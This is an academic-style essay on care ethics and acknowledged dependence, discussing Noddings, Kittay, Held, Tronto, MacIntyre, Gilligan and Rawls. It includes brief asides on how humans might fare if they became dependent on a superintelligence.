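# Care Ethics and the Virtues of Acknowledged Dependence

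## Why did some philosophers put dependence at the centre of ethics?

Everyone spends part of their life unable to manage without other people. Infants cannot feed themselves, and illness or injury can make healthy adults dependent again, temporarily or permanently. Many people live with a disability from birth, and those who reach old age often need help again. Care ethics is a family of moral theories that start from relations in which one person meets another's needs. Care ethicists such as Nel Noddings, Virginia Held and Eva Feder Kittay treat unequal dependence as a normal part of human life that a moral theory must account for from the outset. Alasdair MacIntyre reached much the same starting point from the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas.

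Shrader-Frechette (2002), in *Natural Rights and Human Vulnerability*, quotes the opening of MacIntyre's book on dependence, where he writes that how people cope with illness, hunger, mental disturbance or violence is only in small part up to them, and that they mostly owe their survival to others. He complains that moral philosophers from Plato to G. E. Moore mention this only in passing. When the sick and injured do appear in their books, it is as people who might receive kindness from others who are always "continuously rational, healthy, and untroubled". Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre's Philosophy of Mercy's Clandestine Work in a Secular World* explains that MacIntyre means not only bodily need but also a lack of knowledge, skill or company that someone else must supply. Kwan, in *Care Ethics*, extends the point to healthy adults, who can live autonomously only because a great many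 other people maintain the conditions that make this possible.

### The picture they reject

The opposing picture presents morality as an arrangement among independent adults who can benefit or harm one another. Its plainest form is contractarianism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the theory that moral norms get their force from contract or mutual agreement. Roughly, the reasoning is that each person has her own aims and would do better if others left her and her goods alone and cooperated with her. The others want the same from her, so each accepts limits on her own conduct in exchange for limits on theirs, and the limits bind her because she had reason to agree to them.

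This argument depends on the parties having something to trade. It gives them no reason to limit how they treat someone who can neither help them much nor hurt them. In *Applied ethics*, Eggers reports the common objection that contractarians therefore cannot give children, disabled people, future generations or animals anything like the moral status most people think they have.

The seventeenth-century contract theorist Thomas Hobbes asked his readers to imagine men springing out of the earth like mushrooms, already grown. Keller (1997) reports that one critic calls this the "ultimate picture of autonomy", in which the self is bound only by rules it has given itself and relationships it has freely entered. The critic adds that women who have spent their lives looking after other people will not recognise anyone they know in this picture.

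A contractarian can fairly answer part of this criticism. Hobbes's image of men springing from the earth fully grown was a thought experiment, and nobody believes that people begin life as adults. Parties to a contract may also love their children and include protections for them in its terms. But those protections then depend on some adult's affection, and a child whom no contracting adult loves has no claim. Critics also sometimes describe contract theory as broader than it is. John Rawls, the leading contract theorist of the last century, wrote about political justice, and one can hold a contract theory of politics without holding one of morality.

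In *The ethics of care*, Kittay extends her objection beyond contracts to any ethics that puts the autonomous individual first and takes "reciprocal exchanges between equals" as the model of how people should treat each other. She argues that an emphasis on choice leaves out people whose cognitive impairments make choosing difficult, and that contempt for dependence hides the work of the people who look after them. She does not reject autonomy altogether, but says that such an ethics needs an ethic of care to correct it.

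### Gilligan and Kohlberg

Care ethics came into philosophy largely through a dispute in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg, at Harvard, held that people develop morally through six stages in a fixed order, grouped into three levels. A child first judges from its own point of view, then from that of its society, and may finally reach universal principles of justice, which let it judge without regard to its own needs or the values of those around it. Kohlberg derived the stages from a study that followed boys and men over time. When he later assessed women, they typically scored at stage three, where being good means pleasing or helping others and having their approval.

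Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, thought the scale itself might be at fault. In *In a Different Voice* (1985), an essay she first published in 1977 and later expanded into a book, she described developmental theory as an arc "from infantile dependence to adult autonomy". Anyone who measures growth by independence will score attention to relationships as a failure to grow up. Gilligan pointed to the paradox that women were judged morally immature for the same sensitivity to other people's needs that had always earned them praise.

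In Gilligan's best-known illustration, two children, Jake and Amy, are asked whether Heinz should steal a drug that his sick wife needs and he cannot afford. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, Jake treats the case as a sort of maths problem with people in it and concludes that Heinz should steal the drug because life outranks property. Amy disagrees, because Heinz might go to prison and leave his wife with no one to look after her. She thinks the druggist would find a way to help if someone explained the situation properly. Amy looks evasive on Kohlberg's scale because she will not rank life against property. Gilligan read her as answering a different question, about how to keep people from harm when they must go on living with one another.

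Gilligan also interviewed women who were deciding whether to end a pregnancy, and let them define the moral problem themselves. They talked more about conflicting responsibilities than about competing rights. She found a sequence of development in their answers too, from concern for oneself through concern for others to a more general view, but it was based on a different idea of what morality is about.

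The claim about women has not held up very well, at least in its simple form. Tronto (1987), in *Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care*, cites Lawrence Walker's 1984 review of the research, in which most studies found no difference between the sexes on Kohlberg's kind of test. Where a difference did appear, it was among women with fewer chances to take on varied roles in society. Gilligan replied that those tests measure only reasoning about justice, which was her original objection to them. That is a reasonable defence of her method, but she still needs separate evidence that women and men differ on care. According to Macmillan's *Moral Development*, later research did find differences, but smaller ones than she had expected.

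Tronto suggested instead that people learn to attend to others' needs because they depend on the goodwill of the powerful. If so, the "different voice" belongs to subordinates of both sexes. Her evidence was thin, as she more or less admitted. Nobody had yet used Gilligan's methods with minority groups, so she relied on published interviews in which Black, Chicano and Native American speakers criticised white Americans for not caring enough. Her advice to philosophers has lasted better. She wrote that they should stop arguing about whose voice it was and ask whether care makes an adequate moral theory.

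Noddings published *Caring* in 1984 with the subtitle *A Feminine Approach to Ethics and Moral Education*. For the 2013 edition, as Metz and Miller note in The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2016), she changed "Feminine" to "Relational" and agreed with critics that the old word had not conveyed what she meant. Kittay's *Love's Labor*, on equality and the care of severely disabled people, and MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* both came out in 1999. MacIntyre's book grew out of lectures he gave to the American Philosophical Association in 1997. In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), Held presented care as a moral theory fit for political and global questions as well as for families.

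A theory centred on dependence may still fail to protect dependent people. Shrader-Frechette makes this objection to MacIntyre, who denies that natural or human rights exist and has compared belief in them to belief in witches. She considers the 28,000 widows of Kabul in 2000, when the Taliban government shut bakeries that gave some of them work. She argues that a philosopher who rejects rights must offer such women something equally strong, and she doubts that MacIntyre can. She would keep his account of vulnerability and add something like human rights to it.

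### Dependence and the ways of paying it back

Dependence is needing someone else's help to live, develop or act. A man with a broken hip depends on whoever brings him his meals. Dependence is asymmetric when one person needs the other far more than the other way round, as with a newborn and its mother. Heavy dependence can also be symmetric, as when two climbers on one rope need each other equally.

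Direct reciprocity means returning a benefit to the person who gave it, as when one neighbour lends another a ladder and borrows a drill from him the next week. In indirect reciprocity, the return goes to someone else or comes from someone else. A woman whose parents sat up with her through childhood fevers sits up with her own daughter. Someone who helps a stranger because she may one day need another stranger's help is also relying on indirect reciprocity.

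These distinctions matter because fair exchange can account for some dependence but not all of it. Its defenders can say that most dependence evens out in the end, since babies grow up and some of them nurse their parents. That reply works for many families, but it fails for a child who will need full care all her life and will never be able to return it to anyone.

### Aristotle on friendship

Aristotle's account of friendship, in Books VIII and IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (written around 350 BCE), is the classic alternative to trade as a model of give and take, and a more attractive one. He argues that nobody is friends with wine, because wine cannot love anyone back and it would be absurd to wish it well for its own sake. We wish a friend good for the friend's sake. If the other person does not return the wish, it is only goodwill, and two people who wish each other well are still not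 friends if neither knows of the other's goodwill. Reciprocal friendship, then, is a relation of mutual goodwill that both sides recognise and in which each gives something the other values.

Aristotle thinks people form friendships because they find each other useful, pleasant or good. Friends who value each other for their usefulness part when the advantage ends, because they loved the profit rather than each other. These friendships produce most of the quarrels, since each party suspects he got the worse deal. A man may call something a gift but expect as much or more in return, and complain when he doesn't get it, so Aristotle says he was really making a loan.

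The best friendship is between good people who are alike in virtue and love each other for what they are. It takes time and is rare. Each friend gets back something like what he gives, and Aristotle says this is how it should be. But neither friend gives for the sake of the return, which comes about because each wants the other's good. Anyone who rejects friendship as a model for unequal relations because it is disguised commerce overlooks this motive.

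Aristotle also allows for friendship between unequals, such as parent and child or ruler and subject. The two sides should not give the same things. The better or more useful party should receive more love than he gives, and this proportion restores a sort of equality. The weaker side receives more material help and gives honour in return. The honour need not match the benefit, because no one could fully return what his parents or the gods have given him, and a friend need only do what he can.

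Aristotle thinks friends can differ greatly in merit, but only up to a limit, which he does not define exactly. Two people cannot be friends if one is as far above the other as a god is above a man. He gives the example of two childhood friends, one of whom stays a child in intellect while the other becomes a fully developed man. They no longer enjoy or mind the same things and cannot share a life. The grown man should remember their old intimacy and make some allowance for it, but he cannot go on treating the other as a friend.

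Aristotle is not entirely consistent about this. A few chapters after ruling out friendship with the gods, he speaks of "the friendship of children to parents, and of men to gods", as love for something good and superior. Perhaps he is using the word more loosely there. His remarks on mothers are harder to reconcile with his definition of friendship, which requires that love be returned. He observes that some mothers hand their children over for others to raise, go on loving them, and are content to see them do well, even when the children do not know them and give nothing back. He takes this as a sign that friendship lies more in loving than in being loved. A care ethicist would say that he was describing a different relation but had only the word "friendship" for it.

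### When the weaker party is everyone

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. People living alongside one might come to depend on it for almost everything, from medicine to running the economy, and have little to offer that it could not make or do better itself. Contract theory looks unpromising here, at least once humans could no longer do much to help or hinder the superintelligence, because all of humanity would then be among the people whom contractarians have trouble protecting.

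Aristotle's account of friendship between unequals does somewhat better, because the weaker side can give honour in return and need only give what it can. That helps only if the machine values honour from humans and bears them goodwill. The gap between them might also be so wide that Aristotle would rule out friendship altogether. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has suggested the relation between a mother and her baby as a model instead. The baby has almost nothing to offer in exchange, yet usually does well. Care ethicists and MacIntyre have studied relations this unequal for decades, although nearly always with a human on the stronger side.

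## What makes a relation a caring one?

A stronger person can provide for a weaker one without caring for him. Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, imagines a Mr Smith who pays for his elderly mother's nursing home but never visits, writes or telephones. If challenged, he might answer that he pays the bills, and Noddings would say that he wants credit for caring. Or he might say that he worries about his mother all the time and finds it an awful burden. Noddings thinks this concern is more for himself than for his mother.

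Noddings treats caring as a relation between two people, the "one-caring" and the "cared-for", who must both contribute to it. She concludes that no list of good deeds can define caring. Most later writers call the one-caring the carer.

### What the carer does

The carer's part starts with engrossment, or attention to the other person's situation as he experiences it. This differs from imagining how one would feel in his place, which is still thinking about oneself. In a chapter of *Caring* that Aiken reprints in *Feminist Ethics*, Noddings imagines having lunch with a colleague she has never respected. He begins to talk openly about his time in the wartime navy and how it led him to teaching, and for a while she sees the scene as he does. She thinks no better of his work afterwards, but she is now prepared to care for him.

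Engrossment comes with what Noddings calls motivational displacement. The carer's energy goes into the other person's needs and projects, and she acts for him much as she would for herself. Noddings's example is a maths teacher whose pupil hates maths. If the teacher cares, she starts from how maths looks to him (bleak, jumbled and above all boring) and helps him find his own reason for learning it, or lets him reject it honestly. If she tried to get him to love maths, she would be projecting her own enthusiasm onto him, even though pupils who enjoy a subject do better at it.

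A caring relation doesn't have to be intense or last long. Someone who stops for a stranded motorist may be engrossed in his trouble for ten minutes and then forget him. Noddings was describing human carers. Whether a machine could be engrossed in anyone is a separate question.

Noddings admits that her whole project depends on how a carer knows that she has taken in what the other person feels, and not made it up. She says that engrossment is a matter of feeling and makes no claim to knowledge, and compares it to a toothache. The sufferer may be wrong that the trouble is in her tooth, but she can't be wrong that it hurts. The comparison doesn't help Noddings much, because a pain belongs to the person who feels it, whereas a mother who feels her son's distress may be feeling distress that he does not have. She can find out only by watching how he responds, so the cared-for has a practical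 role as well as a moral one.

### What the cared-for gives back

Noddings sums up her analysis in two conditions. W and X are in a caring relation if and only if:

1. W cares for X, with engrossment and motivational displacement, and
2. X recognises that W cares for X.

She does not require W to know that X recognises W's care, and X need not care for W. If both conditions still hold when W and X change places, the caring is mutual. Her account requires much less of the weaker party than Aristotle's account of friendship does.

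"Recognises" is also meant broadly, since the cared-for doesn't have to put anything into words. Noddings describes a mother with two babies. One watches her face and answers her smiles and frowns, while the other looks across the room. The mother is a little ashamed that she enjoys the first baby more. A pupil responds by thinking aloud and using what the teacher has shown him for his own purposes. Noddings calls this reciprocity, but these responses aren't given in exchange for care. The baby wriggles in his bath because he is delighted, and the pupil's progress benefits the pupil. The teacher also gains from it because she already wanted him to do well.

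If the pupil did try to repay her, he would probably learn less. Noddings quotes the teacher John Holt, who watched a girl called Barbara answer another teacher's question about fractions with "seven-ninths". The teacher hesitated, and Barbara went red, stared at the teacher instead of the coloured rods on the table, and said "nine-sevenths". Holt saw no sign that she knew why the second answer was right. She had been trying to work out what the teacher wanted. For the same reason, Noddings thinks a carer may welcome a response but should never demand one.

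A teacher has to see the lesson from the pupil's side as well as her own. Noddings agrees with the philosopher Martin Buber that if the pupil also came to see it from the teacher's side, they would be becoming friends. Noddings regards an unequal meeting between teacher and pupil as good in its own right, not as an inadequate friendship.

Noddings's two conditions also make sense of Aristotle's mothers, who love children that do not know them. These mothers meet the first condition but not the second, so Noddings would accept that they care for their children but deny that they are in a fully caring relation with them.

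### Natural and ethical caring

A parent who gets up at night for a crying baby usually wants to do it, however tired she is. Noddings calls this natural caring, and she does not count it as a moral achievement, since other animals look after their young too. Ethical caring begins when the feeling "I must" conflicts with "I do not want to". The carer then remembers times when she cared well or was well cared for, and acts as the person she was then and would like to be.

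Immanuel Kant gave moral credit to what people do from duty but not to what they do from love. Noddings accepts the distinction but doesn't rank duty higher. For her, ethical caring exists to restore or imitate natural caring, and nobody could do it without remembering some experience of being in a natural caring relation. She believes everyone has this experience, because nobody survives infancy without care. That seems too quick, because a baby needs food and warmth to survive, and a series of people like Mr Smith could pay for those.

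### How far the obligation reaches

Since caring takes two people, Noddings denies that anyone can care for everyone. She thinks people who try end up only talking about it. On her account, a person must care for someone if they have a relation, or could have one now, in which he can respond and his response can reach her. When these obligations compete, whoever can grow most in the relation has the stronger claim, so a baby's claim is far stronger than a cat's. A person can also be prepared to care for some strangers before meeting them, as a teacher is for next year's pupils because of their link to this year's.

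Nel Noddings writes that she is not obliged to care for starving children in Africa, a claim that has probably lost her more sympathy than any other. Her reason is that the children's response to her care could not reach her unless she abandoned the people she already cares for. She may still choose to help. An appeal can also be passed along to her, as each circle of neighbours that runs out of means asks the next, but she is obliged only once someone she meets asks her.

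The philosopher Peter Singer objected that an ethics built on reciprocity leaves out future generations and needy people far away. Noddings replies that he has contracts in mind, while she asks only that the cared-for be able to respond. This answers the charge that she reduces ethics to bargaining, but the people Singer was worried about still can't respond to her. On his example of nuclear waste, she says that nobody can predict the consequences and that the waste may one day become a resource. That uncertainty is a poor reason to think we owe future people nothing.

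According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she later accepted a stronger obligation to "care about" distant people, as a motive for working towards justice, though she still held that no one can care for them all. Other care ethicists have gone further. Stephanie Collins, in *Care Ethics: The Four Key Claims*, argues that a relation matters because of its value to the people in it, and that this gives us reason to form valuable relations that do not exist yet. Someone who supports an institution that feeds a distant child has formed one, even if the child never hears of her. Collins's conditions for a duty to help include an important unmet need, the ability to meet it and a reasonable cost, but not a response from the person helped.

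Noddings's treatment of animals raises another difficulty. She holds that people must not hurt any animal without justification, but beyond this she thinks she owes something to cats and nothing to rats. She has kept cats and they have responded to her, so she can't turn a stray away. She would shoot a rat at the door, though cleanly. She sees that this looks capricious, and answers that affection creates real obligations, though nobody has to enter into such relations with animals. She does not think people can opt out of relations with each other in this way, because their common humanity puts them permanently in potential relation. So she bases obligations to people on species membership, when responsiveness was supposed to be the basis. A superintelligence that reasoned in the same way would share no common humanity with people to stop it from treating them as she would treat the rat.

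### Care as a process

Joan Tronto starts from the work of care rather than from a pair of people. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993) she divided it into four phases, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a virtue for each. *Caring about* is noticing a need, which takes attentiveness. *Taking care of* is accepting responsibility for the need and arranging for someone to meet it. *Care-giving* is the hands-on work, which takes competence. *Care-receiving* is the response of the person cared for, and the others need enough responsiveness to see things from that person's position. A different person may handle each phase. A neighbour notices that an old man has lost weight, his daughter orders meals for him, a driver brings them, and he eats them or leaves them on the step.

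On this account, Mr Smith does take care of his mother, and the staff of the home give her care, but there may be nobody who checks whether it suits her. Tronto uses the term "privileged irresponsibility" for the position of people who can afford to buy care and then ignore how well others provide it.

Joan Tronto added a fifth phase of care, caring with, in *Caring Democracy* (2013). This phase requires that a society's way of meeting needs also fit its commitments to justice, equality and freedom, so that citizens can trust one another to share the work over time. Eva Feder Kittay develops a similar idea in her theory of justice.

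Tronto and Berenice Fisher defined care broadly, as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. Critics complain that this includes nearly every human activity. The definition suits hospitals and nursing homes better than Noddings's account of care as a relation between two people, but Noddings can explain why someone in a well-run hospital may still feel that nobody cares.

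### Does care have to be received?

Care ethicists disagree about whether care depends on the recipient recognising it. In *The Completion of Care*, Kittay (2014) takes a stricter view than Noddings and holds that an action becomes care only when the other person takes it up as care. She relies on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between words for tasks and words for achievements, and thinks that "care", like "cure", is a word for an achievement. A doctor can treat a patient who stays ill, but she has not cured him until he is well.

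Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, discusses Kittay's example of someone who waters a plant from a nearby glass that turns out to contain vinegar. The plant dies, and Kittay expects most people to agree that good intentions did not make this care. She says a person whose efforts nobody takes up may deserve praise for altruism or even heroism, but not as a carer.

Kittay also has a moral reason for holding that good care needs the endorsement of whoever receives it. Disability theorists and others have long suspected that care is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. If good care needs the recipient's endorsement, then help that someone does not want can't be good care. In the Ethics of Care interview *The completion of care as taking up of another’s actions as care*, Kittay agreed that if people don't thank the carer later, perhaps what the carer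 did wasn't care. Engster (2026) argues in *Does Care Need Completing?* that this attempt to separate care from paternalism runs into many problems of its own.

A good test of the disagreement is a nurse looking after a man in a coma. She washes him, turns him to prevent bedsores and talks to him as she works, but he gives no sign of noticing. Bennett uses a similar patient to argue against the comparison with curing. Doctors can cure the man's pneumonia without his knowing about it. If a cure does not need the patient's recognition, the comparison gives no reason to think that care does.

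Kittay can offer some reply, because she lets the kind of uptake vary with the recipient. A plant takes up care by thriving, so perhaps a man in a coma takes it up by healing. But she requires a person to endorse the care, and he can't. She could say that whether he was cared for depends on whether he later wakes up and approves. But suppose two nurses do the same work for two men, one of whom recovers and is grateful while the other dies. Only the first nurse would then have cared for her patient, and I doubt many people on the ward would accept that.

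Bennett prefers to say that care comes in degrees. The nurse cares for her patient, and her care may be good or even the best possible in the circumstances. He leaves open how to measure these degrees. Tronto's later work offers some help, since she allows that when the receiver cannot respond, others in the setting may be able to judge how well the care is working.

Bennett makes the same complaint about Noddings, that she allows only for care or no care, which seems unfair to me. Noddings says that a carer whose care does not reach the other person may still truthfully say "I care", and that the caring is then partly actual. On her view the nurse cares, but the nurse and the patient are not in a fully caring relation, which seems about right. Bennett is more convincing when he says that Noddings accepts so many kinds of response that it is hard to know what would not count as one. The response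 may also be insincere, since Noddings herself describes people who feel no care from someone but generously behave as though they did.

Carers could take refusals very seriously, as Kittay wants, without concluding that nobody can care for the unconscious, if they distinguished a patient who refuses from one who cannot respond. The nurse has a reason to stop and think again when a conscious patient pushes her hand away, but she has no such reason with the man in the coma.

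### A duty to receive care graciously

If care does depend on its reception, the cared-for can spoil it. Kittay quotes Noddings's remark that how good one person can be depends partly on how the other receives her. Since Kittay holds that care is complete only when it is received, she infers a duty to receive it graciously. Roughly, someone who needs help and is given it well wrongs the giver if he rejects it out of pride. MacIntyre also counts receiving well among the virtues. The duty does not depend on Kittay's strict view of completion, because a man who snarls at a kind nurse treats her badly even if she has still cared for him.

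The duty can apply only to people who are able to fulfil it, which excludes newborns and people in comas. Carers could also use it against the people who depend on them. Noddings thinks that the cared-for should generally try to respond, at least while the two must stay in contact, but she puts the greater responsibility on the carer. She describes mothers who "live for" their children and expect the children to be happy for the mothers' sake. These children take on the role of carer because they have to manage their mothers' feelings.

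### What babies expect

Noddings's model of the cared-for is very often a baby. In *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?*, Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025) review experiments, several from their own laboratories, on whether babies recognise care as anything more than warmth and milk. They propose that, before they can talk, infants have a rough theory of caring relations as intimate, altruistic and asymmetric. Because researchers can't ask them, they record where infants look and for how long.

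In one study, infants of eight to ten months watched an actress and a puppet eat from the same slice of orange, which adults take as a sign of closeness. A second actress passed a ball back and forth with the same puppet. The puppet then sat between the two women and began to cry. The infants looked first at the woman who had shared the orange, as if they expected her to respond. When a new puppet cried instead, they showed no such expectation. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary.

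Another set of experiments dealt with asymmetry. Infants saw a small cartoon character dance with a large one and with another small one, touching both. When the small character in the middle cried, the infants looked first and longer at the large one. This effect disappeared when the characters danced without touching. When the character in the middle was large and cried, the infants did not seem to expect help from either of the others.

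| Who cried | Did the characters touch? | Whom infants seemed to expect to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Small character | Yes | The large character |
| Small character | No | No clear expectation |
| Large character | Yes | No clear expectation |

This is decent evidence that babies expect large characters to help small ones when the two are close. It is weaker evidence that they think of the help as altruistic, because a baby might expect the large character to come without knowing whom it means to benefit. None of these experiments tested whether babies expect the small character to give anything back.

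Thomas and colleagues also cannot say how much of the expectation is innate. In an earlier study, infants watched a large oval ignore a small oval's crying. The infants who were surprised were those with a secure attachment to their parent or with more responsive parents, so experience of care may shape what a baby expects of it. Almost all the infants in this research were American, Canadian or European. Babies may connect care less closely with size in places where older children do much of the caring.

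## Is care a matter of justice as well as feeling?

A mother who gets up three times a night for a crying baby also needs sleep, meals and an income, which the baby can't provide. Noddings wrote a great deal about their relationship but much less about who provides for the mother. Eva Feder Kittay treats the mother's support as a question of justice. Every society needs people to do such work, and in *Love's Labor* she asks what everyone else owes them.

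Kittay has lived with this question for most of her adult life, because her daughter Sesha has cerebral palsy and severe intellectual disabilities. Sesha will never walk, talk or read, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. Other people wash, feed and dress her and wheel her into Central Park. She also needs company and love, since she connects with people mainly through affection and delight. Her parents, both busy professionals, looked after her for long hours and also paid a full-time carer. They needed still more help when she was ill or had seizures, because she could not tell anyone where it hurt. A family with less money would have had to give up paid work to find those hours.

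### Who looks after the carer?

Kittay separates inevitable dependence, such as a baby's, from dependence that people have created. A wife who has no income because she does all the caring at home depends on her husband's goodwill, but a society could arrange work and pay differently. Kittay thinks such created dependence can be oppressive. She regards inevitable dependence as neither good nor bad, and sometimes as an occasion to flourish. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, Kittay (2020) describes people without disabilities as only "temporarily abled" and treats assistance as a resource. One person's dependence may be partly inevitable and partly created. A man in a wheelchair needs someone to carry him up a flight of steps, but he can get up a ramp by himself.

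Kittay uses "dependency worker" for anyone, paid or unpaid, who looks after a person who cannot manage alone. That person's needs often can't wait, so the worker has to put them ahead of her own. Kittay writes that the carer needs a "transparent self", meaning that she can see the other person's needs without her own getting in the way. The carer still has needs that someone must meet, so this is not a call for self-sacrifice. While she is caring for someone without pay, she can't earn a living and comes to depend on a husband, a relative or the state. She takes on another person's burdens as well as her own, but receives less than one person's share of the benefits.

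Kittay wrote the book partly to explain why American women had won formal legal equality but still lacked equality in practice. She argues that a person can live as an independent citizen only if somebody else does the caring. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she observes that some women could leave traditional caring roles only because other women took them over. So even if more women do the jobs that men do, women will not have equality in practice until men do more of the care.

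The claim that carers become dependent fits some of them better than others. A hospital nurse on a decent salary depends on her employer just as a bus driver does. A daughter who gives up her job to nurse her father is in a worse position, since she has lost her income and can't easily leave if whoever supports her treats her badly. Even the nurse has less freedom than the bus driver in one respect, because she can't walk away from a helpless patient until somebody relieves her.

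### What Rawls left out

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles free and equal people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Behind this "veil of ignorance" nobody knows whether she is rich or poor, talented or not, so nobody can rig the rules in her favour. Rawls argued that people in this position would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and an economy in which any inequalities benefit the worst off. To compare how well off people are, he used a list of "primary goods", which anyone would want whatever else she wanted. They are basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers of office, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

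Rawls also assumed, for simplicity, that all citizens are fully cooperating members of society over a complete life. In the University of Waterloo's *9.a.1. Kittay’s critique of Rawls*, the lecturer remarks that the theory could almost be for a world of working-age adults who are never ill or disabled. The assumption excludes Sesha even if citizens need only cooperate fully over the course of a life. If they must do so at every moment, it also excludes a child or a man in bed with pneumonia.

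In *The Benefits and Burdens of Social Cooperation*, a chapter of *Love's Labor*, Kittay objects that Rawls's list of primary goods omits care. Suppose two families have the same income, rights and opportunities, but one has a daughter who will need lifting, washing and feeding all her life. The two families are equal on that list, even if the daughter's mother has hardly slept for years. Kittay would add care to the list, so that people could count on help when they were dependent and on support when they had to look after someone else.

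Kittay makes a similar addition to Rawls's view of citizens. He credited them with two moral powers, a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life, and she thinks the ability to give and receive care is just as essential. She also questions whether a dependency worker fits his description of free citizens as the source of their own claims. A mother who fights a school to get her son a classroom assistant is making a claim, but it starts from his needs, and she may have neglected her own to pursue it.

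According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kittay proposes adding a third principle of justice to Rawls's theory. Under this principle, people would receive care according to their need and give it according to their capacity, and social institutions would provide carers with resources and opportunities.

### Doulia

Kittay argues that society must support those who care for dependents, just as they support the dependents. She calls this principle "doulia", after the postpartum doula, whose main job is to look after a mother following a birth so that the mother can look after the baby. The doula might cook dinner or do the laundry while the mother feeds the baby.

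The baby does nothing for the doula and can't repay his mother. His mother does get something in return for her work, but from the doula, whom she may never have helped. This is indirect reciprocity, and it extends beyond these three people, because somebody looked after the doula when she was a baby. Kittay imagines a spiral of such relations reaching through past and future generations. She bases her idea of equality on the fact that everyone in it is "some mother's child".

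Kittay argues that taxpayers who have never met the mother still owe her support, partly because they benefit from her work, since no society could continue unless people brought up its children. This is a good argument for supporting the parents of future nurses and taxpayers, but a weaker one for supporting Kittay's own household, because most strangers gain little from the care Sesha receives. To include carers like these, Kittay also needs a claim about equal worth. Anyone who survived infancy did so because someone thought her worth caring for, and Kittay infers that other people, carers included, are worth caring for too. This doesn't quite follow, because a person might think he was merely lucky in his mother. But if he believes he deserved to be fed as a baby, he'll find it hard to say why Sesha doesn't, or why the person who feeds her should go without care.

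Kittay wants the public to pay for professional doulas, in the broad sense of people whose job is to care for carers. She would also give carers an income, much as unemployment insurance supports people out of work. Under the US Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993, many employees can take up to twelve weeks off to look after a newborn or a sick relative, but their employers don't have to pay them, so the Act meets only part of what doulia requires.

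Kittay later decided she had been wrong to think about doulia one country at a time. Many women leave their own children for years to look after children or old people in richer countries. The money they send home is a form of care, but it can't easily make up for their absence. If people have a right to support when they care for their families, a country can't consistently secure that right for its own citizens by relying on foreign carers who lack it.

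Doulia gives carers support in return for the burdens they take on. A machine that could look after millions of people with almost no burden to itself would have no claim to that support, though human carers working alongside it still would.

### How Rawlsians reply

The people behind Rawls's veil don't know whether they will fall ill or have to nurse a parent, so self-interest alone should lead them to insure against both. In Patheos' *For Mother's Day*, a defender of Rawls argues that his theory already includes care and benevolence, so Kittay's extra primary good and extra principle are unnecessary. This is a fair answer for people who are dependent only for a time, but it doesn't help Sesha, because the people behind the veil know that they will cooperate fully over their lives and so have no reason to insure against a life like hers.

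Rawls meant to deal with the simpler case first, and he could drop that assumption at a later stage. Cynthia Stark suggested in 2007 dropping it once the people behind the veil come to settle the minimum that society guarantees to everyone. Since they might then turn out to be severely disabled, they would choose a minimum that covered people in that position. Sesha would presumably get her income and services this way. Kittay could still object that able people draw up the basic principles and dependents come in afterwards.

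In *Dependency in Justice*, Bhandary (2010) proposes adding modified versions of some of Kittay's changes to Rawls's theory, enough to support much of the work that carers do. She rejects Kittay's other changes as incompatible with Rawls, and argues that they would not bring in people who are utterly dependent anyway. For example, if people qualify for justice through Kittay's extra moral power, the ability to give and receive care, then anyone who can't do so in any recognisable way is still excluded. Kittay has separately defended the moral standing of people with severe cognitive disabilities.

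Rawlsians can probably include dependency workers in their theory, since these are capable adults doing necessary work on bad terms. Including people who will always be dependent is harder. A Rawlsian can argue for protecting them, but the justification is still what able people would want for themselves in case they became disabled. Kittay thinks a theory of justice should count dependents from the start.

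### Held's alternative to economic man

Virginia Held criticizes the model of "economic man", the self-interested agent of economic theory, who deals with others by voluntary agreement. She asks what social relations would look like if they were modelled on the relation between a child and a "mothering person", who may be a man or a woman. The child did not choose this relation. Economic man wants little from his neighbours except to be left alone, but a baby would die if everyone left it alone. A good parent also uses power over the child to make the child less dependent on that power, whereas economic man would not use power over a competitor this way.

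Like other critics of contract theory, Held thinks the picture of economic man is inaccurate. She also thinks it does harm, because people who think of one another as self-interested strangers come to behave that way. As evidence she cites studies in which economics students cooperated less than other students and were more inclined to free-ride, which she blames on their repeated exposure to the economic model. But some of the difference may predate their studies, if selfish people are more likely to choose economics.

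Held treats care as both a practice and a value. The practice is work that people can do well or badly, such as dressing a wound so that it doesn't become infected. The value provides standards for judging that work, including sensitivity, trust and mutual concern. Held needs these standards because much existing care is unjust or becomes controlling. She includes the practice because kind feelings alone don't get the work done, so on her view a caring person must be good at caring as well as have the right motives.

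The philosopher Diemut Bubeck puts less weight on motives. She defines care as meeting, face to face, a need that the other person can't possibly meet for herself. Cooking for a small child is care, while cooking for a husband who could cook for himself is a service. Bubeck does not require any emotional bond. Held argues that, by this definition, someone could feed and hug a child while wishing it dead, and his care would have as much moral worth as a loving parent's. She considers this fatal to Bubeck's view. The example shows that motives affect how good the care is, but it doesn't quite show that the child received no care. Bubeck also has a practical reason for her definition, since a government can make sure that every frail person has someone to wash and feed her but can't order anyone to be fond of her.

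### Care as the wider setting for justice

Held argues that justice and care both belong at home and in public life. Families need justice to protect their weaker members from violence and to divide the housework fairly. Public services need care because a welfare office could pay every claimant exactly what justice required, but do it so grudgingly that they felt ashamed to be there.

Held once thought of justice as the minimum everyone is owed, and care as what people do beyond it. She came to doubt this because care has minimums of its own. A child needs affection as well as food to develop normally, and a court can't award affection. She now holds that people should seek justice within a wider setting of caring relations. Most families in history have had little justice, she argues, but care and life went on in them. Without care there can be no justice, because no child would live long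 enough to have rights that anyone could respect.

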